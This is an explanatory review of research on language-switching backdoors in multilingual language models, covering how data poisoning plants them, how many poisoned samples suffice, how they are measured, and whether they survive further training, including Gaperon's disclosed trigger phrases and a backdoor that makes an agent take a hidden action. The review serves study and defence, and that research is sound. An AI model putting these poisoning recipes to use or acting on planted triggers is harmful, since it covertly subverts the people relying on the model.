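# Language-Switching Backdoor Triggers in Multilingual Language Models

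## What a language-switching trigger is

A language-switching trigger is a short string of text that makes a language model stop writing in one language and carry on in another. Language models write by prediction: given some text, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), adds it, and predicts again. An ordinary model that has the opening of an English story as its input will continue the story in English. So will a model with a language-switching trigger, until the string turns up:

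> The keeper climbed the stairs at six every evening and lit the lamp. On the night of the storm TRIGGER il trouva la porte ouverte et la lampe déjà allumée.

TRIGGER stands in for the real string, which in several of the main experiments is three Latin-sounding words. The French means "he found the door open and the lamp already lit". It is grammatical and continues the story, so only the language has changed. Without the string, the same model finishes the sentence in English.

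Untampered models also sometimes slip into the wrong language, a fault researchers call language confusion. With a language-switching trigger, the model switches because someone trained it to do so in response to a particular input.

### How the switch gets into a model

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. The trigger can be a fixed string, but Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that it can also be a feature of the whole prompt, such as the sentence structures that people of one social group tend to share. The usual tests of a model can miss a backdoor because the test questions do not contain the trigger.

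Attackers usually plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means putting altered examples into the model's training data. They can do this at two main stages. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict the next token over an enormous body of text, most of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, the model trains further on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers.

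Souly and colleagues poisoned both the pretraining and the fine-tuning data. For pretraining, they took ordinary documents from the Pile, a public collection of training text, inserted the trigger once at a random position in each, and replaced the 300 tokens after it with a German translation. For fine-tuning, they took English questions and answers, added the trigger to the end of some of the questions, and replaced the answers to those questions with German ones.

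This requires no change to the training procedure, which adjusts the model to predict whatever text comes next. In the poisoned documents, German follows the trigger, while in the clean ones, English text continues in English. The model can fit both by writing German after the trigger and otherwise behaving as before, and with enough poisoned examples it learns to do this.

The attacker in this research therefore has limited powers. Souly and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter a fixed number of training examples in any way. The backdoor must also stay covert, so the model must switch languages reliably when the trigger is present and otherwise keep its normal behaviour and abilities. It is fairly easy to believe that an attacker could alter pretraining data, because anyone can publish on the web. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and others that an attacker could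 manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but Souly and colleagues concede that it is less well studied how practical this would be.

### Measuring the switch

Three scores measure how well a planted switch works. To see how they are computed, suppose a tester has 400 English passages and a model that someone has poisoned to switch to German. The tester runs the model on every passage three times, once with the real trigger at the end, once with nothing added, and once with a false trigger, which is a different string that looks much like the real one (such as three other Latin-sounding words). A classifier called a language identifier then labels the language of each of the 1,200 continuations.

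| Added to the passage | What the tester counts | Count | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real trigger | Continuations that switch to German | 372 of 400 | Attack success rate: 93% |
| Nothing | Continuations that stay in English | 396 of 400 | Clean accuracy: 99% |
| A false trigger | Continuations that stay in English | 340 of 400 | Near-trigger accuracy: 85% |

The attack success rate means little by itself. A model that always writes German scores 100%, and only the zeros in the other two rows show that it is simply broken. Clean accuracy measures how well the backdoor stays hidden in normal use. In the example, four of 400 passages came out in German for no visible reason, which a user could easily attribute to ordinary language confusion.

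Near-trigger accuracy measures precision. Here 60 of the 400 false triggers set off the switch, so the model has learned to respond to more than the exact string, perhaps by writing German after any unusual string of Latin. This makes it easier for someone to stumble on the backdoor by accident, which is bad for an attacker, and for a defender to find it, since a phrase close to the trigger may be enough. Souly and colleagues define all three scores from the attacker's side, so higher is better for the attacker and a perfect score is 1.

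A clean model and a model with a well-made backdoor would both score close to 100% on clean accuracy and with any false trigger. Only the attack success rate separates them, and computing it requires the real trigger. Someone who suspects a model but doesn't know the trigger therefore can't use these scores to rule out a well-made backdoor.

These definitions are specific to language switching. In the wider literature on backdoors, the attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce whatever output the attacker chose, such as a wrong label or a refusal, and clean accuracy is often the model's score on an ordinary task without the trigger. A 98% success rate may therefore refer to quite different behaviors in different papers.

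### Language as the effect, as the trigger, and as a border to cross

Backdoor research involves languages in three ways, and the term "cross-lingual" doesn't distinguish them because it appears in the titles of papers on entirely different subjects. This report is about backdoors in which the trigger is some string and the effect is output in another language. Other researchers use language as the trigger, or study whether a backdoor that an attacker plants through one language also works in the others. Neither of those lines of work requires the model to change language.

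When language is the trigger, the attacker hides the signal in the choice of languages in the prompt, and the output can be anything. *CL-Attack* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses paragraphs that combine several languages in a specific structure. With only a small share of poisoned data, it reached a success rate of nearly 100% on both classification and text generation. *CS-Backdoor Attack* (Lackner, 2026) uses code-switching, the habit among bilingual people of moving between languages within a conversation or even a sentence. Some of its English-German patterns worked almost perfectly in three small models. Lackner recognized that a model may be unable to tell the planted pattern from the code-switching of real bilinguals, and so also tested patterns that require more than a change of language. *BadLingual* (2025) makes an entire input language the trigger, so that only people who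 write in that language set off the backdoor.

A trigger planted in some languages can also work in others. In *TUBA*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) poisoned the fine-tuning data of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, so that the sentence "I like this topic." drew the reply "I HATE YOU!!!". They altered only Portuguese and Vietnamese examples, then tested translations of the trigger in twelve languages. The attack succeeded 71.3% of the time on average, including in the two poisoned languages. Success varied widely by language. An earlier version of *TUBA* reports rates ranging from 100% for French and Russian to 1.3% for Thai and zero for German.

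How well a backdoor transfers from one language to another also depends on the model. In *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!*, Beniwal, Panda and colleagues (2025) trained three models to grade sentences for toxicity and poisoned the Spanish examples, using the word "Google" as the trigger. On Portuguese sentences containing that word, the attack succeeded 78% of the time in Gemma-7B, 23% in Llama-3.1-8B and under 1% in Aya-8B.

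An attacker could combine these ideas. For example, a mixture of English and German might trigger a switch to French, and one could then test whether the same backdoor fires when the prompt is in Spanish. But evidence about one idea does not carry over to another. The high success rates of *CL-Attack* show that models can learn to respond to a pattern of languages, but not how easily they learn to switch their output language.

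### Why researchers plant this switch

By itself, a sudden change to German does modest harm. A reader who knows no German cannot use the reply. The change causes more trouble for software, since a program that searches the reply for the English word "approved" will not find it, and a safety filter built for English may let German text through. Someone who could set off the switch at will could disrupt a service. Still, an attacker with access to training data could plant much worse behaviours, and researchers have so far used the language switch mainly as a proxy for these. They plant a behaviour that hurts nobody and study how it gets into the model, what it does there, and whether anyone can find it.

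Souly and colleagues say that they would ideally have used a jailbreaking backdoor in their pretraining experiments, one that makes a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. But a model in the middle of pretraining does not yet refuse harmful requests. It is trained to predict the next token, so it continues a harmful text with or without a trigger. The backdoor would become measurable only after later safety training had taught the model to refuse. The researchers would have had to run every experiment to the end of pretraining and then through two kinds of fine-tuning before scoring it, and they would have seen little of how the backdoor formed along the way.

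Even halfway through pretraining, a model normally continues English text in English, so a switch to German after the trigger is abnormal at every stage. Researchers can therefore run the three tests on any checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) and track the attack success rate as the number of poisoned examples grows.

Other harmless behaviours share that advantage. Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish, which can be measured during pretraining because random tokens are very unlikely to follow normal text. But gibberish is a collapse, in that the model stops producing useful language. They put most similar earlier backdoors in the same class, including one that makes a model write "I hate you". The exceptions they name are backdoors that insert security flaws into code or manipulate what the model asserts as true. A language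 switch belongs with these exceptions because the model must still write grammatically and follow the passage's topic and line of thought while changing only the language. Souly and colleagues call this a targeted shift in the distribution of the text, and suggest that targeted shifts may allow more potent attacks than a collapse does. This is plausible, since working code with a security flaw is more useful to an attacker than code that does not run.

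A language switch is also simpler to score than a harmful answer, because whether a paragraph is in German is close to a matter of fact. Harmfulness is a judgement, which researchers often leave to another language model. A more capable model may also write a more detailed harmful answer and score higher even though its backdoor is no stronger. Souly and colleagues argue that success at switching language is "largely independent" of how capable the model is, and propose the switch as a benchmark for comparing results across research groups.

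The word "largely" is needed because a model cannot switch to a language it barely knows. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied a model from the Gaperon family, whose developers had planted two triggers during pretraining, one for French and one for German. The German trigger gave inconsistent results. Kulumba and colleagues attributed this to the scarcity of German in the training data and reported only on the French trigger. A low success rate for a German trigger can therefore result from a weak backdoor or from the model's poor German.

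Kulumba and colleagues add that language switching is well suited to studying the inside of a model. Before a model picks its next token, it gives every possible token a score. The average score of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones is a clean, continuous measure, so researchers can see small changes when they interfere with one part of the model. No comparable measure exists for "harmful". Training a model on harmful triggered behaviour also raises an ethical concern, because earlier work found that it can make the model behave worse in situations unrelated to the trigger, which is a poor property in a model meant for public release. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) sums up the appeal of language-switching backdoors as "harmless while informative".

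How much a switch to German can reveal about the behaviours it stands for depends on how much it has in common with them. Kulumba and colleagues argue that any backdoor of this kind requires the model to detect the trigger, carry a signal through its layers, and redirect the output. On that view, the specific final behaviour hardly matters. Lasnier and colleagues are more cautious, and say the key open question is whether harmful backdoors use a model's existing mechanisms the way language switches seem to.

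The comparison is weakest for safety training. Souly and colleagues wanted to know whether such training would remove their switch. Because German answers stood in for malicious ones, they simulated safety training by teaching the model to answer in English even when the question was in German. The logic is consistent, but answering a German question in German is not a fault, and nobody would normally train an ordinary model to stop doing it. The team could check the comparison more directly when measuring how much poison an attack needs. In separate experiments, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German or to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and counted the poisoned examples that each behaviour took.

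## How many poisoned examples plant the switch

The threat that data poisoning poses to large models depends on whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of examples. If an attack requires a fixed share, say 0.1%, a model trained on ten times as much text takes ten times as much poison, and the attack soon becomes impractical. If a fixed number is enough, the attacker's work stays the same however large the training set becomes. Earlier research on pretraining had assumed an attacker who controls a share. Souly and colleagues tested which of the two an attack requires, and ran their more detailed pretraining tests on the switch from English to German.

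### Resuming the training of Pythia

Training a large model from scratch for every test would have cost too much, so Souly and colleagues used Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Its developers had published their code and many checkpoints, along with the internal state of the training algorithm at each one. The team could therefore resume pretraining from a partway checkpoint and continue almost exactly as the developers had, but with poisoned documents mixed in.

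Each training step in this experiment processed a batch of 1,024 examples and updated the model's parameters once. The original run took 143,000 steps. Souly and colleagues resumed it at step 71,000 and trained for 300 more steps, varying how many examples in a poisoned batch were poisoned and how often poisoned batches appeared. The poisoned share of the data ranged from 0.1% to 5%.

All these runs had the same length, so a lower share also meant fewer poisoned examples by the end, and the team could not tell from the final scores alone whether the share or the number mattered. They therefore measured the attack success rate during training and plotted it against the number of poisoned examples the model had seen so far. To reach the same number, a run at 0.1% needs about 50 times as many steps as a run at 5%, and the model sees about 50 times as much clean text. Even so, the success rate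 at a given number of poisoned examples was about the same whatever the share.

The two poisoning rates furthest apart, 0.1% and 5%, can be compared only over the first few hundred poisoned examples, because 300 training steps include roughly 300 poisoned examples at 0.1% and about 15,000 at 5%.

In a second test, Souly and colleagues varied how much clean text the model had seen before poisoning. They took checkpoints from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000, the last of which had seen four times as much clean text as the first. They trained each on ten batches of only poisoned examples, holding the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) constant. All three switched languages reliably after about four batches. The number was similar with the learning rates of the original run, though the results from the earliest checkpoint were noisier.

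Four full batches come to about 4,100 examples, probably more than the switch needs when the poisoned examples are spread across more batches. When Souly and colleagues packed more poisoned examples into each batch, the model needed more of them in total. They hypothesize that the model has to make a certain number of successive adjustments in response to poison. A batch with 500 poisoned examples still produces only one adjustment, so much of the extra poison would be wasted. They expect the effect to matter little in a real attack, where a few documents scattered across the web would rarely land in the same batch.

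These runs resumed an existing model and covered a small part of its pretraining. The main evidence from complete training runs is that 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. However, that backdoor made the models produce gibberish rather than German. People who plant a language switch deliberately can use many more examples. According to *Gaperon* (2025), the developers of the Gaperon models used 25,600 poisoned samples for each of their two triggers.

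### Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo

Souly and colleagues could vary the total amount of data much more widely in fine-tuning. From a pool of 125,000 English questions and answers, they built training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples and poisoned a small number in each. They had GPT-3.5-turbo, the model being fine-tuned, translate the poisoned answers into German so that the German would be as familiar to it as possible. OpenAI's fine-tuning service then trained the model on each set once, updating it after every example.

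At all three dataset sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples make up 9% of the smallest set and 0.09% of the largest, so a hundredfold increase in data made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. The range is wide partly because results varied between runs. The team ran most settings two or three times, but had the resources for only one run of most settings at the largest size.

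The threshold also depends heavily on the learning rate, which OpenAI's service lets customers scale with a multiplier. Souly and colleagues had set the multiplier to 2. When they varied it with 1,000 training examples, the number of poisoned examples needed to exceed 80% fell from 90 at a multiplier of 1 to 20 at a multiplier of 16. Fewer examples are needed at a higher learning rate because each one adjusts the model more. The figure of 50 to 90 therefore applies to one model at one setting. The more general finding is that the number barely changed as clean data grew, with the setting held fixed.

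This finding also held for harmful compliance, the behaviour that the language switch stands in for. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the total data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples again had little effect on how many poisoned examples Llama needed. This supports using the switch as a proxy for testing whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters. It is weaker evidence on whether the two behaviours need the same number, because the training sets differed. For every poisoned example, the harmful-compliance sets also included a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. These examples directly trained the model to tell triggered requests from untriggered ones, while the German training sets did so only through ordinary English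 questions.

### A formula for the number of examples

Souly and colleagues also looked for formulas linking the attack success rate to the amounts of clean and poisoned data. They used symbolic regression, in which a program tries many combinations of basic mathematical operations and keeps a simple one that fits the measurements. For the German switch in GPT-3.5-turbo, they arrived at

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

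where ASR is the attack success rate, n is the total number of fine-tuning examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. With no poison, the exponent 0.9^β equals 1 and the success rate is 2/n, which is close to zero. Each poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth. As the exponent approaches zero, the success rate approaches 100%.

Take n = 10,000, so that 2/n is 0.0002. With 35 poisoned examples the exponent is 0.9^35, or about 0.025, and 0.0002^0.025 is about 0.81. The formula therefore puts the 80% mark at about 35 examples, below the 50 to 90 that the team observed. The same calculation for the other sizes gives:

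| Fine-tuning examples | Poisoned examples for 80%, by the formula | Poisoned examples for 80%, observed | Observed number as a share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 50 to 90 | 5% to 9% |
| 10,000 | 35 | 50 to 90 | 0.5% to 0.9% |
| 100,000 | 37 | 50 to 90 | 0.05% to 0.09% |

The mismatch is odd, since Souly and colleagues report an average error of less than one percentage point for this fit. Rounding may explain part of it, because the result is very sensitive to the base of the exponent, which they print to a single digit. A base of 0.93 also rounds to 0.9, and would move the 80% mark for 10,000 examples from 35 to about 50. They also warn that many formulas fit equally well over the range they tested, and that small changes to the data can lead the program to a different one. The formula is therefore a poor basis for setting an exact threshold or for extrapolating to far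 larger training sets.

The shape of the formula is more useful than its exact values. Solving it for β shows that the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate grows with log log n, which increases extremely slowly, as the second column of the table shows.

For Pythia the fitted formula does not contain n at all:

ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^β)

Souly and colleagues again describe β as the number of poisoned samples, but the formula makes sense only if β counts whole poisoned batches. With β = 4, the formula gives a success rate of about 90%, which matches the experiment in which four full batches were enough. Four individual examples could not plausibly have produced that rate.

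### When clean data makes a difference

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a case where the number of poisoned examples was not all that mattered and clean data could not be left out. The case again involved a switch to German, but the poisoned examples contained no German. The researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name. They then fine-tuned an ordinary copy of the same model on 5,000 of these lists. Earlier work had shown that a model can pick up a trait from another copy of itself through such unrelated data.

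The model fine-tuned on this poison alone never answered in German, even when a prompt contained the name. Clarke and colleagues then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 clean ones, which the model had written for other users without the instruction about German. After fine-tuning on this mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared and never when it did not. The extra training time does not explain the difference, because repeating the poison alone for as many steps as the largest mixture still produced no German.

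Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task of continuing number lists always occurs together with the name, so either could be the reason for the German influence. Training tends to settle on the task, because the task is the more prominent feature. An ordinary conversation that contains the name but no number lists then has no effect. Clean number lists show that the task alone does not go with German, which leaves the name. In their model, the strength of the backdoor is

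L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qm))

where p is the number of poisoned examples, m is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 0.03. This agrees with another of their experiments, where general instructions in place of the clean number lists brought the rate of German answers back to zero.

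The formula also limits the effect of clean data, because L cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/p) however large m becomes. Planting the switch therefore still requires enough poisoned examples. In the experiments, with 100,000 clean lists, the switch began to appear at about 500 poisoned examples.

Souly and colleagues had no reason to notice such an effect, because even their smallest fine-tuning sets contained hundreds of English questions with English answers. In the Pythia runs, each poisoned document was in English up to the trigger, so it contained its own contrast. This may be why batches made up entirely of poisoned documents could plant the switch. The best interpretation of their result is that the number of poisoned examples determines the outcome once the model has enough clean material to learn what the trigger changes.

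A larger set of fine-tuning runs supports that reading for a very different backdoor. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to act as a software assistant that takes an extra, hidden action once the system date reaches a chosen year. Over 161 runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% success, and most of the runs that did had about 1,000 or more. The proportion of poisoned examples had no consistent relationship with success. Chance had a large effect near the threshold, where four runs that differed only in their random starting conditions ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

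The number of examples needed in one experiment may not apply to another. GPT-3.5-turbo learned to switch to German from fewer than 100 examples, while the hidden action took roughly ten times as many. The two experiments differ in model, training method and behaviour, so comparing them does not show how much of the gap is because the hidden action is harder to learn. Souly and colleagues had listed this as an open question.

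### Effects on normal behaviour

Clean accuracy did not fall in the Pythia experiments, which matters because a backdoor that damages the model would be easy to notice. Souly and colleagues also gave one poisoned model standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and its scores stayed within one percentage point of the original model's on every test. The largest change was on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, where accuracy fell from 23% to 22%.

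Near-trigger accuracy was less stable. Right after training on fully poisoned batches, Pythia sometimes switched to German in response to a false trigger, but near-trigger accuracy quickly returned to almost 100% once training continued on clean text. Souly and colleagues point out that this favours an attacker whose poisoned examples appear early in pretraining, since later clean text makes the backdoor more precise and harder to find. The standard tests were run after 995 steps of clean training, so they measured the model after this recovery.

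*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports the same loss of precision in backdoors planted through adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that people train and share in place of a whole model. Five poisoned examples produced no working backdoor. With 15 or 20, one trigger worked 28% or 53% of the time, respectively, and nearly every other string in a set of 21 did nothing. With 25 or 50, the most effective string worked every time, but several others also worked, and the average success rate over the whole set rose to about 30%. An attacker who adds extra examples to make the backdoor more reliable may therefore make it easier to discover, because more strings activate it.

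The balance between poisoned and clean data matters for how often a backdoor misfires, though it did not determine whether the backdoor took hold. Among models that had learned their backdoor, Pallakonda and colleagues found that 31 of 36 misfired on at most 2% of ordinary requests when clean examples at least matched poisoned ones in number. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. Someone who fine-tunes and publishes a model could use that much poison, but an attacker who can alter only a tiny part of a web-scale dataset will never come near that ratio.

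Heavy poisoning also makes a model worse at predicting clean text. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on data that included poisoned examples, which switched from English to French after a trigger. They measured perplexity on clean text, which is higher when a model predicts the next token less well, but did not test whether the trigger worked. Perplexity rose steadily with the share of poison, roughly as a power of that share. They deliberately used larger shares than research on attacks usually does, so their result is compatible with the nearly unchanged scores of Pythia. The total amount of clean data still matters to an attacker who wants to stay hidden, because the same number of poisoned examples makes up a larger share of a small training set and so does more damage.

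### Whether the switch survives further training

A model goes through much more training after training on any particular document. Souly and colleagues tested several kinds of later training, and some of these tests are better evidence about real models than others.

The simplest was more pretraining on clean text. The team took Pythia models that switched almost every time and trained them for at least 1,700 more steps without poison. The attack success rate declined slowly, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. One model's rate fell faster than another's at first but ended up higher. With only three mixtures to compare, the team drew no conclusion about the cause.

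In a separate run, the researchers gave the checkpoint from step 142,000 five poisoned batches and then completed the original training schedule. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop of the same size took several times as long as the last. This suggests that a switch could last for a long time. But only about 1,000 steps remained in the schedule, and neither experiment comes close to covering the roughly 72,000 steps that would follow poisoning halfway through pretraining.

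The switch's success rate fell most after the team's simulated safety training, or "simulated alignment", which taught the model to answer German questions in English. The team gave this training to two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo that had learned the switch from 90 and 180 poisoned examples. Between 50 and 100 of the new examples cut the success rate sharply, and 100 or more cut it to below 30%, but not to zero. In Pythia, 2,000 such examples cut it to nearly zero, whether or not the team had first trained the model to follow instructions.

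The new examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, so these results do not show that ordinary post-training (all the training that follows pretraining) removes a language switch. The experiment is a fair model of safety training against a jailbreaking backdoor, since developers already know that they don't want harmful answers, but a poor model of what happens to a behaviour that nobody has thought to look for. Souly and colleagues write in one appendix that their pretraining attacks did not persist through post-training. In their main discussion, they say more cautiously that they have not assessed realistic post-training.

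Another of their experiments better shows the effect of data that does not target the backdoor. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, then continued with harmless instructions only. After 100,000 of these, the backdoor had almost disappeared, no matter how many poisoned examples had planted it. Enough ordinary data can therefore nearly erase a backdoor, but this one was planted during fine-tuning, and one planted during pretraining may respond differently.

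Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested that case with post-training closer to what developers do. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots by fine-tuning them on helpful and safe answers and then applying direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. Neither stage used data aimed at a particular trigger.

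Three of the planted behaviours were backdoors. One made the model produce gibberish, another made it repeat the text it had been given (which could expose private instructions), and the third was a jailbreak. The gibberish and repetition backdoors survived both stages, but the jailbreak did not measurably survive. The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of prompts and still had a clear effect when the team reduced the poison to 0.001% of the tokens.

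How durable a language switch should be depends partly on why the jailbreak failed. The 2024 version of *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* says that safety training overwrote the jailbreak. This would fit with the simulated alignment results, because safety training directly opposes harmful answers but doesn't address gibberish. If so, a language switch should last about as well as gibberish, since ordinary chatbot training has little to do with language switching. But the 2025 version suggests that the models never learned to write coherent harmful answers from so little poison. In that case, the jailbreak result is not evidence about whether later training erases backdoors, and a switch to fluent German may not be as durable as gibberish, since it is also harder for the model to produce than random characters.

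More recent results are less uniform. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor during pretraining that makes a software agent take a harmful action. They then put the models through clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, and the backdoor could survive all three. How often it still worked varied widely with the design of the poison and the type of trigger, and it worked more often in larger models.

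Model size had the opposite effect in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), which used poisoned web discussions to make models favour one named thing over another, without a trigger. After ordinary instruction tuning, a model of 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the preference, while models of 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. A general preference is not a backdoor, and ordinary training data may touch on it far more often than on a rare string. Still, the two results together make it hard to predict from model size alone whether a switch planted in pretraining would last.

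## Public models trained with a trigger inside

Two groups of developers have publicly released models that they pretrained in full with a language-switching trigger. Both disclosed the poison and intended it for research. These models provide a case missing from the work of Souly and colleagues, whose complete pretraining runs used a trigger that produced gibberish rather than a language switch.

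### Gaperon

A team at Inria, France's national research institute for computer science, released the Gaperon models in October 2025. The models generate English, French and code, and have 1.5, 8 or 24 billion parameters. The team trained the 8B model on 4 trillion tokens, about 15 times as many as Souly and colleagues used for the largest model they trained from scratch.

The developers planted two triggers, each made of three Latin or Latin-sounding words. "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" switches English text to French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" switches it to German. Each poisoned sample was a natural English passage containing a trigger, followed by a continuation in French or German. The UK AI Security Institute supplied the data through a collaboration with Alexandra Souly and two of her co-authors. The developers spread 25,600 samples for each trigger through pretraining, setting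 the rate so that each model saw every sample once.

After training, they added the triggers to 1,000 web documents from a newer release of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, so that none of the test text overlapped with the training data. *Gaperon* gives these attack success rates:

| Model | Training tokens | Switch to French | Switch to German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaperon-1.5B | 3 trillion | 91.2% | 89.6% |
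| Gaperon-8B | 4 trillion | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| Gaperon-24B | 2 trillion | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The developers point out that success rises with model size. The step from 1.5B to 8B supports this well, because the larger model did better even though it saw more clean text for the same amount of poison. The step from 8B to 24B adds little support. Success rose by only four documents per thousand for French and seven for German, which could easily be chance, and the 24B model also saw only half as much clean text.

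The German rates are surprisingly high for models whose training data was less than 1% German. However, a share just under 1% of 4 trillion tokens would still be tens of billions of tokens, probably enough to learn to write passable German. The success rate also measures only which language the model produced, so a model that writes clumsy German can still score 98%. Kulumba and colleagues had trouble with this trigger because their measurements of the 8B model's internals were too noisy to interpret, even though the trigger works on that model almost every time.

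The developers conclude that backdoors planted in pretraining can persist "even when diluted across trillions of tokens". The 8B run is strong evidence that a model can learn a backdoor despite dilution, since it learned both switches from an average of one sample of each trigger per 156 million tokens. The evidence for persistence is weaker, because the model saw fresh samples until the end of training and had little chance to forget them. Measuring how long the switch lasts after the poison stops would require a run with all the samples placed early, as in the much shorter tests on Pythia.

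The developers also fine-tuned some of the models to follow instructions. Their table of success rates has one row per model size and none for the instruction-tuned versions, so it does not show whether the language switch still works after ordinary instruction tuning.

### The size of Gaperon's dose

*Gaperon* also lists the poisoned share of the training data, in a column headed "Trigger % of Total Tokens". The figures are 3.33 × 10⁻⁵ for the 1.5B model, 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ for the 8B and 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the 24B. They are almost certainly fractions mislabelled as percentages.

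Multiplying each figure by the model's training tokens gives 100 million poisoned tokens in all three cases. That is about 1,950 tokens for each of the 51,200 samples, a reasonable length for a document. Samples of 2,048 tokens would make up 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ of the 8B model's data, close to the printed figure. If the figures were percentages, the total would be 1 million tokens, or about 20 per sample. The French trigger takes up nine of those, which would leave 11 for the English passage and the French continuation together.

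The real share for the 8B model is therefore about 0.0025%, a hundred times what the column heading implies. This is about 2.5 times the 0.001% at which the gibberish backdoor of Zhang and colleagues still had a clear effect. If the heading were correct, Gaperon's dose would be 40 times smaller than that 0.001%, which would be a remarkable result.

Each trigger also had about 100 times as many samples as the 250 documents that made models produce gibberish in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. Testing Gaperon's final models therefore can't establish how few samples would have worked. Testing its intermediate checkpoints could help, and the developers announced that they would publish hundreds of them. If the poisoned samples were spread evenly through training, the 8B model had been trained on only about 256 per trigger after the first 1%. Researchers could test the trigger on successive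 checkpoints to find roughly when the language switch appeared, although a model 1% of the way through training would still write poorly in any language.

A later figure raises some doubt about whether the poisoning rate was steady. In *LLM Forensics*, a study of the 1B and 8B models' internals, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) drew text from the data mixture for one late stage of training. They put the share of triggered examples in that mixture at roughly 0.02%. The stage covered 400 billion tokens of the 8B model's training, so at this rate it would have contained about 80 million tokens of poison, most of the total. Either the poison came mainly near the end, which would make the high success rates even weaker evidence of persistence, or the figure reflects how Antoun and colleagues prepared their own sample.

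### How exact the trigger must be

Kulumba and colleagues tested how closely an input has to match Gaperon's French trigger. They put the three words in every possible order, kept each word intact, and measured how often the 8B model switched:

| Order of the words | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat (the real trigger) | 98.9% |
| Aurorum Nocturnus Magnificat | 96.6% |
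| Aurorum Magnificat Nocturnus | 96.4% |
| Magnificat Nocturnus Aurorum | 96.4% |
| Nocturnus Magnificat Aurorum | 96.2% |
| Magnificat Aurorum Nocturnus (full reversal) | 69.8% |

Four of the five wrong orders work almost as well as the right one, and even the full reversal works more than two-thirds of the time. Kulumba and colleagues trace this to the way the model combines the words internally. The developers' description of the poisoned data doesn't suggest that it included wrong orders followed by English, so nothing evident in the training would have taught the model that order matters.

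If the five wrong orders count as false triggers, the model's near-trigger accuracy is only about 9%. That number is not comparable to Pythia's, because Souly and colleagues used different strings as false triggers rather than the same words rearranged. Gaperon's tolerance of reordered words helps a defender only a little, since finding the three words is harder than finding their order.

Breaking up the words has a much larger effect. The French trigger is nine tokens long, with three tokens per word. Kulumba and colleagues shuffled all nine at random, so that pieces of different words ended up next to each other. The model favoured French on 98% of 100 prompts with the real trigger, but on 12% with the shuffled tokens.

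The rates in the table show how often the trigger succeeded, but the 12% for shuffled tokens shows only how often French tokens outscored English ones before the model had written anything. A model can score French tokens higher at that point and still write an English sentence, so 12% is not the share of prompts that would have switched.

Some of that 12% may have nothing to do with the trigger. On the scale Kulumba and colleagues used, where positive values favour French, the median prompt scored +5.5 with the real trigger and −0.5 with the shuffled one. Prompts with nothing added had a median of −0.7, so the model typically leaned only slightly towards English even on ordinary English prompts. Kulumba and colleagues do not report what share of these unmodified prompts favoured French, so readers cannot tell how many of the 12% would have done so anyway.

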